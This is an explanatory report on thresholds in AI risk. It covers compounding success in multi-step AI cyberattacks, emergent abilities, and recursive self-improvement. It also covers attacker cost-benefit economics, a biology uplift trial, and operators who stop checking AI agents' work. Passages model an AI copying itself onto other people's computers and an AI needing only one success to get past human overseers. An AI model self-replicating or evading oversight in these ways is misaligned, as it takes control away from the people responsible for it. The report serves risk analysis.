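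A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found much smaller differences on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on tasks in simulated network attacks was 100 percent, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 100 and 85 percent for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52 and 51 percent for avoiding detection. These are not the success rates of steps in Zero Energy, but they show how two models with fairly similar results on single tasks can still differ completely on a long chain. With 94 percent success per step, a 32-step attack would succeed only 14 percent of the time.

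The comparison has weaknesses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI acknowledges GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It also describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so some of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of product.

The test also left out or weakened several parts of the chain that a real attacker would face:

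- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. If breaking in from outside succeeded 30 percent of the time, the full attack could not succeed more often than that.
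- The network had automated security controls but no people or AI systems responding to alerts.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The lack of defenders matters more as the chain gets longer. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and expelling the attacker at each step, an AI that never failed a step would still complete only 19 percent of 32-step attacks. Active defenders also make retries riskier, because each failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the attacker. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", so Zero Energy should not be taken to represent every well-defended network. However, AISI regards its result as a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve performance.

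### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden success in language models before AI could attempt attacks like these. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that their examples included multi-step reasoning. Models performed no better than chance up to a certain size, then did much better.

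Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the scoring. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly right one. If the answer is five tokens long and the model gets each one right with probability p, it scores p^5. Raising p from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises the score from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. Most of the leaps became smooth curves under measures that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

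Later work found cases that the scoring did not fully explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice exams at intermediate points in their training. They compared ordinary accuracy with two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. All three began to improve only after the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. A multiple-choice answer is not a long chain of tokens, so p^n does not explain this result. But scores may climb gradually once they start to improve, so this threshold is not necessarily a jump.

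*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs of models trained on addition. The runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, even when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure based on the model's worst error in each answer. In this case, two runs of the same training process could produce very different abilities, so an average over many runs would look smoother than any single run.

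Evidence from larger collections of models favours gradual change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. Sudden changes in ability therefore appear to be real in some settings but uncommon on broad tests, and many early examples owed much to how researchers scored them.

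All-or-nothing scoring may be better, however, for estimating harm. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know how skill develops, and for that purpose a model that completes 31 of 32 steps is clearly better than one that completes two. But if the damage happens only at the last step, neither model causes any. In that case the risk does rise suddenly, as the all-or-nothing score does, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

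How well this argument applies depends on when the damage occurs. An intruder who never takes over a network may still copy valuable files. Suppose half the harm comes at step 16 and the other half at step 32. With per-step success rates of 90, 95 and 99 percent, expected harm is 11, 32 and 79 percent of the maximum, compared with 3, 19 and 72 percent if all the harm comes at the end. When some of the harm comes before the final step, the risk curve starts to rise earlier and climbs less steeply.

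Before anyone has seen a model complete a whole task, testers can still use measures of partial progress to estimate its chance of doing so, but those measures have to be very precise. If testers know only that the model's success rate per step is between 93 and 97 percent, its chance of completing 32 steps could be anywhere from 10 to 38 percent.

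## Feedback and contests that have a critical value

A chain of steps makes success rise steeply, but nothing changes in kind at any point. With feedback, where each event can cause more events of the same sort, there is a critical value below which the process dies out and above which it can keep growing. The threshold is sharp even if all the underlying factors change smoothly.

### The reproduction number

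Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The same number describes any process in which events cause further events. One initial event, or seed, leads to R events on average in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. At R = 1 the sum no longer has a limit, and above 1 the process can run away.

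It can also still die out, because the first few events may happen to cause no others. Suppose the number of events that each event causes follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events. The probability s that one seed takes off, meaning that its chain never dies out, is then the largest solution of:

s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

| R | Expected total from one seed | One seed takes off | At least one of 100 seeds takes off |
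|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | No limit | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | No limit | 2% | 86% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% | Over 99% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% | Over 99% |

A single chain either stops or keeps growing, but the probability of a runaway changes continuously with R. It is zero up to R = 1, then rises by about two percentage points as R goes from 1 to 1.01. The curve has a kink (a sudden change of slope) at R = 1 rather than a jump. With 100 seeds, the same increase in R raises the probability of at least one runaway by 86 points, and only very fine measurements of R could distinguish that rise from a jump.

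Some of the harm occurs before R reaches 1. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the expected total number of events by ten, although no chain can grow without limit at either value. Growth is also slow when R is just above 1. At R = 1.01, the number of events takes about 231 rounds to grow tenfold on average, while at R = 2 it takes just over three. If a round lasts a day, those times are nearly eight months and about half a week.

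### Nuclear reactions and self-copying AI

The best-known example is nuclear fission. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it in a wider argument about how much warning people will get. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Here, R is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Adding a little more uranium can raise R smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the reaction then grows instead of dying out, even though the physics of each collision stays the same.

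A working reactor contains so many neutrons that chance hardly matters, as with a very large number of seeds. But a reaction can pass the critical value of 1 without causing an explosion. In a uranium reactor, under 1 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds or minutes after the atom splits. If the reaction needs those late neutrons to stay above 1, it grows slowly enough for operators to control it.

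The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that could copy itself onto other people's computers. One simple way to write R is:

R = new copies that each copy makes per day × days before someone removes it

If each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day and lasts three days, R is 0.9 and the copies die out. A slightly better model that makes 0.35 copies a day has an R of 1.05. If defenders then find copies after two and a half days, R falls to 0.875. Whether R exceeds the critical value of 1 therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, so it cannot be determined by testing the model alone.

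The number of computers that copies can reach limits the damage, but raising R past 1 can still increase it greatly. Suppose a million computers are vulnerable, any copy can reach any of them, and none is taken over twice. At R = 0.9, one seed leads to 10 copies on average. At R = 1.1, one seed spreads widely about 18 percent of the time, and when it does, the copies eventually reach about 176,000 computers. The average over all outcomes is roughly 31,000 computers, about 3,000 times as many as at R = 0.9.

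The Poisson assumption may overstate the chance of a take-off. If defenders were equally likely to remove a copy at any moment, many copies would disappear before making any others, while a few would survive long enough to make several. At R = 1.01, a single seed would then take off only 1 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 seeds would take off 63 percent of the time.

Whether harm jumps at a critical value depends on what happens just past it. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a toy model in which harm is zero while a control parameter is below a critical value and can become very large above it. The model uses no data and does not specify what the parameter measures, which might be training compute or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards. In the worked example, the state of the system grows with the square root of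 the distance past the critical value. If harm is proportional to the square of that state, which is one of the paper's options, it rises in a straight line from zero, so there is again a kink at the critical value. Harm jumps only if the system moves directly to a distant state, and the model includes that move as an assumption without deriving it.

Perrier also lets the parameter fluctuate, which smooths the overall risk. Each network still becomes dangerous abruptly at the critical value, but the share of networks above that value rises gradually as the average R rises. If R varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16 percent of networks are above the critical value when the average is 0.95, and half are when the average reaches 1.

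### AI research that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, is feedback on capability itself. The critical value for this feedback separates progress that keeps speeding up from progress that slows down. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, models a world in which AI has taken over AI research. The model holds computing power for experiments constant and makes research labour proportional to the level of AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods. Better software then supplies more labour, which improves the software further.

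A parameter for the returns to research decides whether this loop accelerates. In a simplified version, suppose the software level doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers have become twice as productive in the meantime, so:

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

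The ratio is exactly 1 when r = 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 148 months |
| 0.99 | 0.7% longer | 62 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | 58 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Crossing the critical value of r = 1 makes almost no difference at first. Raising r from 0.99 to 1.01 saves less than four months over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. The difference becomes large only later, because progress keeps slowing if r is below 1, whereas above 1 it keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit. A very rapid take-off requires r to be well above 1, or a fast start.

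The Forethought model has a separate parameter for a fast start, because software progress may speed up as soon as the automated researchers begin work. In that case the pace of progress could jump even with r below 1, though it would then decline.

Estimates of r are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence of increasing returns and argues that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models. If the evidence cannot distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 1.2, ten doublings could take three to twelve years.

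### Bottlenecks in computing power and human work

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding AI labour does not provide more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power)

When computing power is fixed, quadrupling the labour only doubles the pace of research. Software that is twice as good then speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41, which raises the critical value in the simplified feedback model from r = 1 to r = 2. If extra labour achieved nothing without more computing power, no value of r would be high enough.

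In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more experiments as the software improves. If every doubling of the software level also halved the computing power an experiment needs, the critical value would return to 1. The size of this effect therefore matters as much as r, and past gains in efficiency don't establish that it will be large enough.

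Human work can be a bottleneck too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the parts of research other than coding are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The ceiling is easy to calculate when AI speeds up a share c of the work by a factor of f:

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − c + c / f)

If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research.

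### Evidence of feedback at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best public evidence of feedback so far is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

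Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to speed up the researchers to produce this result:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so for overall progress to double, software progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Under the square-root model, that requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

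Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement between this figure and Cotra's calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are often poor judges of their own productivity and each step of the calculation is uncertain. The result depends most on the starting figure for acceleration, which, according to Lorica, falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies. Squaring 1.4 gives a speed-up in labour of only about two, before Cotra's other adjustments.

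Under the formula above, a tenfold speed-up would also require AI to speed up more than 90 percent of the work, however fast it did its own part, leaving less than 10 percent at human speed. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so thinking, reading and discussion would have to go faster along with coding.

Neither figure shows that AI research has passed its critical value. A doubling of the pace could be a single gain from better tools, after which progress continues at the new speed or slows. To show that r is high enough, researchers would have to find that each successive doubling takes less time than the last while computing power stays constant. Cotra notes that even maintaining a faster pace takes more and more help from AI, because ideas become harder to find. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence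 (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that a single step up at Claude Mythos could explain the public models' scores, but not the internal models' scores.

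Statements from Google DeepMind about AI self-improvement differ. In May 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improvement, while Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) observed that AI systems were not yet getting better on their own. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, also of Google DeepMind, told an audience that there were already "the makings of RSI", or recursive self-improvement, and compared it to steam engines that built the next steam engine. Google's October safety report found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some components, with people still involved.

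In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to faster releases, with four Gemini 4 models launched between October 13 and November 18. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

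These statements conflict less if they refer to different things. AI can do much of the work of building its successors without speeding up overall progress, particularly if people must guide most of the changes. Progress may also have sped up between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect, and four launches in five weeks are better evidence of how often Google releases models than of how quickly they improve. The October report is the stronger evidence because it addressed the pace of research directly.

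### Chess and the point of equality

Contests also seem to have a critical value, where the two sides are equally strong. A popular argument uses chess to show that AI could overtake people suddenly. Chess programs supposedly improved by a steady 50 Elo points a year, yet in only ten years a grandmaster went from winning 90 percent of games against them to losing 90 percent.

Elo ratings measure the strength of players, and the difference d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counted as half a win:

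expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

A program with an expected score of 10 percent is 382 points weaker than its opponent, and one with an expected score of 90 percent is 382 points stronger. Moving from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes a gain of about 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate would raise the expected score from 10 percent to only 66 percent. The popular example is right only if programs gained about 76 points a year or the reversal took longer than ten years.

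The expected score also rises gradually. At 50 points a year, it never rises by more than about seven percentage points in a year, even near the point of equality, so a single game has no critical value.

Longer contests come much closer to having a critical value, because luck averages out. If the games are independent and none is drawn, a small advantage in each game becomes a large advantage in a long match.

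| Games in the match | Points gained between a 10% and a 90% chance of winning it | Time at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 763 | 15 years |
| 11 | 266 | 5 years |
| 101 | 88 | 21 months |
| 1,001 | 28 | 7 months |

The reversal is even faster in a contest of attrition. Suppose each side starts with N units of some resource, the loser of each round gives one unit to the winner, and play continues until one side has nothing left. The chance of winning the whole contest is:

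1 / (1 + 10^(−Nd / 400))

This is the Elo formula with the difference in ratings multiplied by N. When each side has 100 units, a gain of only 14 Elo points raises the share of rounds a side wins from 49 to 51 percent, and its chance of winning the contest from 2 to 98 percent. As N grows, the curve approaches a discontinuous jump at the point where the two sides are equal.

### What it would take to outwit people suddenly

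Whether AI would "suddenly outwit" people therefore depends on the kind of contest. Persuading one person in one conversation resembles a single game, so the success rate should rise gradually unless AI is improving very quickly. A long struggle over money, computing power or influence looks more like a contest of attrition, where a slight advantage could decide the outcome.

AI may need only one success in many attempts to get past human overseers. If so, the danger starts well before AI matches people, and anyone watching for parity would miss its start. In chess, a program that needs to win only one of 100 independent games has an even chance of doing so while it is rated 863 Elo points below its opponent. If it gains 50 points a year, it reaches that level about 17 years before it catches up.

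The pace in chess is not a guide to the pace elsewhere either. If an AI gained 400 points a year against an opponent whose rating stayed fixed, its expected score in a single game would rise from 10 to 90 percent in less than two years. But the formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, and people can use AI to strengthen their own side. If attackers using AI gained 400 points a year and defenders using AI gained 350, the gap would close by 50 points a year, as slowly as in the chess example. There is no agreed rating for the many ways AI might outwit people, so how fast that gap is closing is unknown.

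## When attackers start trying and operators stop checking

People's decisions can also create danger thresholds. A criminal decides whether an attack is worth attempting, and a company decides whether to keep checking an AI's work. A small improvement in AI can change either decision, so harm can rise abruptly while the AI's abilities grow smoothly.

### When an attack is worth attempting

For an attacker who wants money, an attempt pays on average when:

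probability of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

Suppose running an AI agent against a company costs $85, and a successful attack brings in $10,000. The attacker breaks even if 0.85 percent of attempts succeed (85 / 10,000), so an AI that fails 99 times out of 100 is already worth using.

If every attacker faced the same costs and gains, harm would jump once attacks became profitable. Suppose each attempt costs $85, each success gains the attacker $10,000, and victims lose what attackers gain. Attacks then break even at a success rate of 0.85 percent. Suppose also that attackers could make 100,000 attempts a year. At a success rate of 0.8 percent, nobody attacks, because each attempt would lose $5 on average. At 0.9 percent, attackers make all 100,000 attempts, 900 succeed, and victims lose $9 million.

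Because attempts are cheap, they start to pay at a success rate far below what would count as reliable. An AI that completes 86 percent of the steps in a 32-step attack completes the whole attack about 0.85 percent of the time. If error rates halve every four months, as assumed earlier, attempts start to pay about 11 months before the AI succeeds half the time and 22 months before it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

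It is also hard to test whether a model falls below such a low threshold. Shah and colleagues describe using capability tests to argue that misuse is implausible because a model lacks the necessary skill. By the standard used earlier for cyber ranges, testers would need to see 433 failures in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 0.85 percent. AISI usually makes ten attempts. At $85 each, 433 attempts would cost about $37,000.

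*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the same condition from the defender's side. Attacks become unprofitable when defenders block a share greater than 1 − cost / gain, which is 99.15 percent in this example. If the cost of an attempt fell to $8.50, that threshold would rise to 99.915 percent.

### What attempts cost and earn

The $85 figure is illustrative, but real runs cost a similar amount or less. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's harder tasks cost nearly $100 a run.

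Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An attack is profitable when this is less than the gain from a success. A method with a lower success rate can have a lower cost per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If cost is proportional to tokens, the long run costs 25 times as much but succeeds only six times as often. An attacker with thousands of interchangeable targets would choose short runs, while one who wants to break into a particular company might pay for long ones.

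In an Anthropic Fellows project, Xiao, Killian and colleagues came close to testing the attacker's rule directly. They ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain), none of which had a known flaw. All the attacks were simulated. Each run cost $1.22 on average, and two runs succeeded, earning an average of $1,847. The break-even success rate was therefore 0.066 percent, and the observed rate was 0.070 percent. The agent made a net profit of $109 per successful attack, although it failed on more than 99.9 percent of the contracts.

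Two successes are too few to establish that such scanning is profitable in general. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.25 percent, which extends well below and well above the break-even rate. But a real attacker independently exploited one of the two flaws four days after the agent found it, and took about $1,000.

The 2026 paper *DoGNAVY-Exploit* describes a system of the same name that runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a benchmark of 869 software vulnerabilities. The table compares the system's results with GPT-5.5's on the same benchmark and with those of the smart-contract experiment.

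| AI and task | Cost per case | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new smart contracts | $1.22 | 0.07% | $1,738 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.2 | $4.80 | 9.1% | $53 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 | $20.91 | 18.1% | $116 |
| GPT-5.5, same vulnerabilities | $35.43 | 14.8% | $239 |

GLM-5.3 exploited twice as many vulnerabilities as GLM-5.2, but each success cost more than twice as much. GLM-5.2 had the lowest success rate of the three systems on this benchmark, yet it might be the most attractive to someone attacking many targets at once. The smart-contract figure is much higher partly because most of those contracts probably had no flaw to find.

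An attacker's potential gain can also rise faster than capability. In Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, the share of smart-contract flaws that AI agents could exploit rose from 2 to 56 percent in about a year, counting only flaws that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. That is a 28-fold increase, but the money the agents could have taken rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million, because two of the flaws accounted for 92 percent of it. The potential harm therefore depended heavily on which contracts the agents could break, which the success rate did not show.

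Defenders can scan for flaws too, but they may have less financial reason to. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimate that when one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, scanning becomes profitable for attackers at an exploit value of $6,000, but for defenders only at $60,000.

### Costs that cheaper AI leaves in place

The price of running an AI is only part of the cost of an attack. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* counts the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. The number of mules thieves can recruit limits them more than the number of passwords they can steal.

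If human labour and the risk of punishment add $500 to the cost of each $85 attempt, the break-even success rate rises from 0.85 to 5.85 percent. Making the AI free would lower it only to 5 percent. When AISI tested one of its own computing environments, a frontier model found a multi-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, but some of the testing still needed human work. When the testers used AI to analyse source code, their most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise, which took more human time than any other approach.

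Costs also explain why many possible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that a thief could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. If AI makes that research cheap, an old attack can become profitable without any new technique.

Cheap attempts also let attackers choose victims less carefully. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs 5 percent of attacks to succeed, the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If only 0.85 percent of attacks need to succeed, a sign about 85 times as common is enough.

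Attackers have different costs and opportunities, so they need different success rates before an attack is worthwhile. At $85 an attempt, someone who would gain $1,000 needs a success rate of 8.5 percent to break even, while someone who would gain $100,000 needs only 0.085 percent. As AI improves, attackers therefore start at different times, and the number of attempts climbs gradually. It could still rise abruptly if costs fell for many attackers at once, for example because someone released a free hacking tool.

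Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported something like this in autumn 2026. In September, software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

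The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. These findings fit an explanation based on lower costs better than one based on new skills. But a marked rise over three months could be a sudden jump or a steep but continuous increase, and growing attention to AI may have made victims more likely to notice its use.

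The rule works least well for attackers who do not want money. A government that wants one rival's secrets might accept a one in 10,000 chance of success, and a vandal might attack for recognition. The formula still holds if "gain" means whatever the attacker values, but outsiders can't put a figure on that, so they can't calculate the danger line.

### Biological uplift and the missing step

In biology, the step that holds back the whole chain may be skilled manual laboratory work. Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI, can therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly once AI helps with that step.

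*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

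The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

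The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Four of the five tasks had a combined 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers pooled the results using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical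 task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

Trouble with one step may explain why earlier progress did not lead to more completions. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they frequently gave wrong technical answers on another core task, and AI users requested the right materials no more often than the others did. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

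The trial is good evidence against a very large average benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer, or about novices who are skilled at using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so completing every task would not have shown that a participant could carry out a whole project.

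A null result from 2025 also doesn't rule out uplift from 2026 models. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available partway through it. If one difficult task kept people from finishing, a model that solved it could raise completion far more than the trial's average suggests. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still considered the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical limit.

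Attempts might increase before uplift does, because attackers act on the success rate they expect. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Would-be attackers who similarly overestimate AI might start too early and mostly fail, but more attempts still make it more likely that one succeeds.

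### When checking stops paying

The people who use AI agents for ordinary work face a decision of their own. For an operator, meaning the person or company that runs an agent, checking its work pays when:

error rate × loss per error > cost of a check

If each undetected error costs $200 and a check costs $5, checking saves money when the agent makes errors in more than 2.5 percent of tasks. The table assumes that a check finds every error and that the operator follows the rule exactly.

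| Error rate | Operator checks? | Undetected errors per 1,000 tasks | Operator's cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 0 | $5,000 |
| 2.6% | Yes | 0 | $5,000 |
| 2.4% | No | 24 | $4,800 |
| 1% | No | 10 | $2,000 |
| 0.5% | No | 5 | $1,000 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 2.6 to 2.4 percent, operators stop checking its work, and undetected errors jump from zero to 24 per 1,000 tasks even though the AI has improved. Further improvement reduces undetected errors, so the danger is greatest just after checking stops.

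The operator's costs barely change at that point, so it has little reason to notice that anything has gone wrong. The jump matters more when other people bear part of the loss. If each error also costs customers $800, society would benefit from checks until the error rate fell to 0.5 percent. The operator would still stop checking at 2.5 percent, leaving customers with losses of up to $20,000 per 1,000 tasks.

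Checking can also fail because there is too much to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can produce work faster than people can review it, and that this weakness can exist long before any failure reveals it. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 tasks a day, and the agents' output grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tasks a day while their error rate halves from 6 to 3 percent. Undetected errors rise from zero to 270 a day, even though each additional check would still be worth doing.

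### Automation complacency

People usually stop checking gradually. Research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine less closely, goes back decades. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When machines take over routine work, the people supervising them lose the practice they need to step in when the machines fail. One of the 12 AI users interviewed for the paper described examining a system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job.

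The same researchers then watched 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a hidden fault that the test did not detect in the other two. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they left it in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

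A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six participants, and over the whole experiment success was about the same before and after an obvious failure.

The experiment does not test the 2.5 percent rule, because the agent's error rate never varied and the participants did not bear the consequences of its mistakes. But the agent's first answer was wrong in four of the six tasks, so checking was clearly worthwhile, and people still missed most of the hidden faults. Checking can therefore get worse long before anyone decides to stop doing it.

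Operators also stop checking sooner when checks are poor. If a check finds only 39 percent of errors, it stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls to about 6.3 percent, rather than 2.5 percent. When the operator stops checking, undetected errors rise from about 38 to 63 per 1,000 tasks. This is a smaller proportional increase than in the earlier example because many errors were already getting through.

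Evidence from everyday use is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify "approval fatigue" as a central weakness: users who see many permission requests start approving them without looking. In its system card (published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives people reasons to do less of it.

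However, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. The agents stop to ask for guidance more often on complex tasks. Some people may therefore be replacing routine approval with fewer, better-chosen interventions. People also guided or contributed to most code changes at Google DeepMind. None of this measures how many serious errors reviewers miss.

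### Required reviews and rare disasters

A law or company policy can require checks even when they cost the operator more than they save it. At an error rate of 1 percent, the operator in the first example would spend $5,000 on checks to prevent $2,000 of its own losses. The rule would prevent the jump as long as people did the checks properly, but the operator would have a financial reason to make them as quick as possible. An inspector who only counted completed reviews couldn't tell whether they had been rushed.

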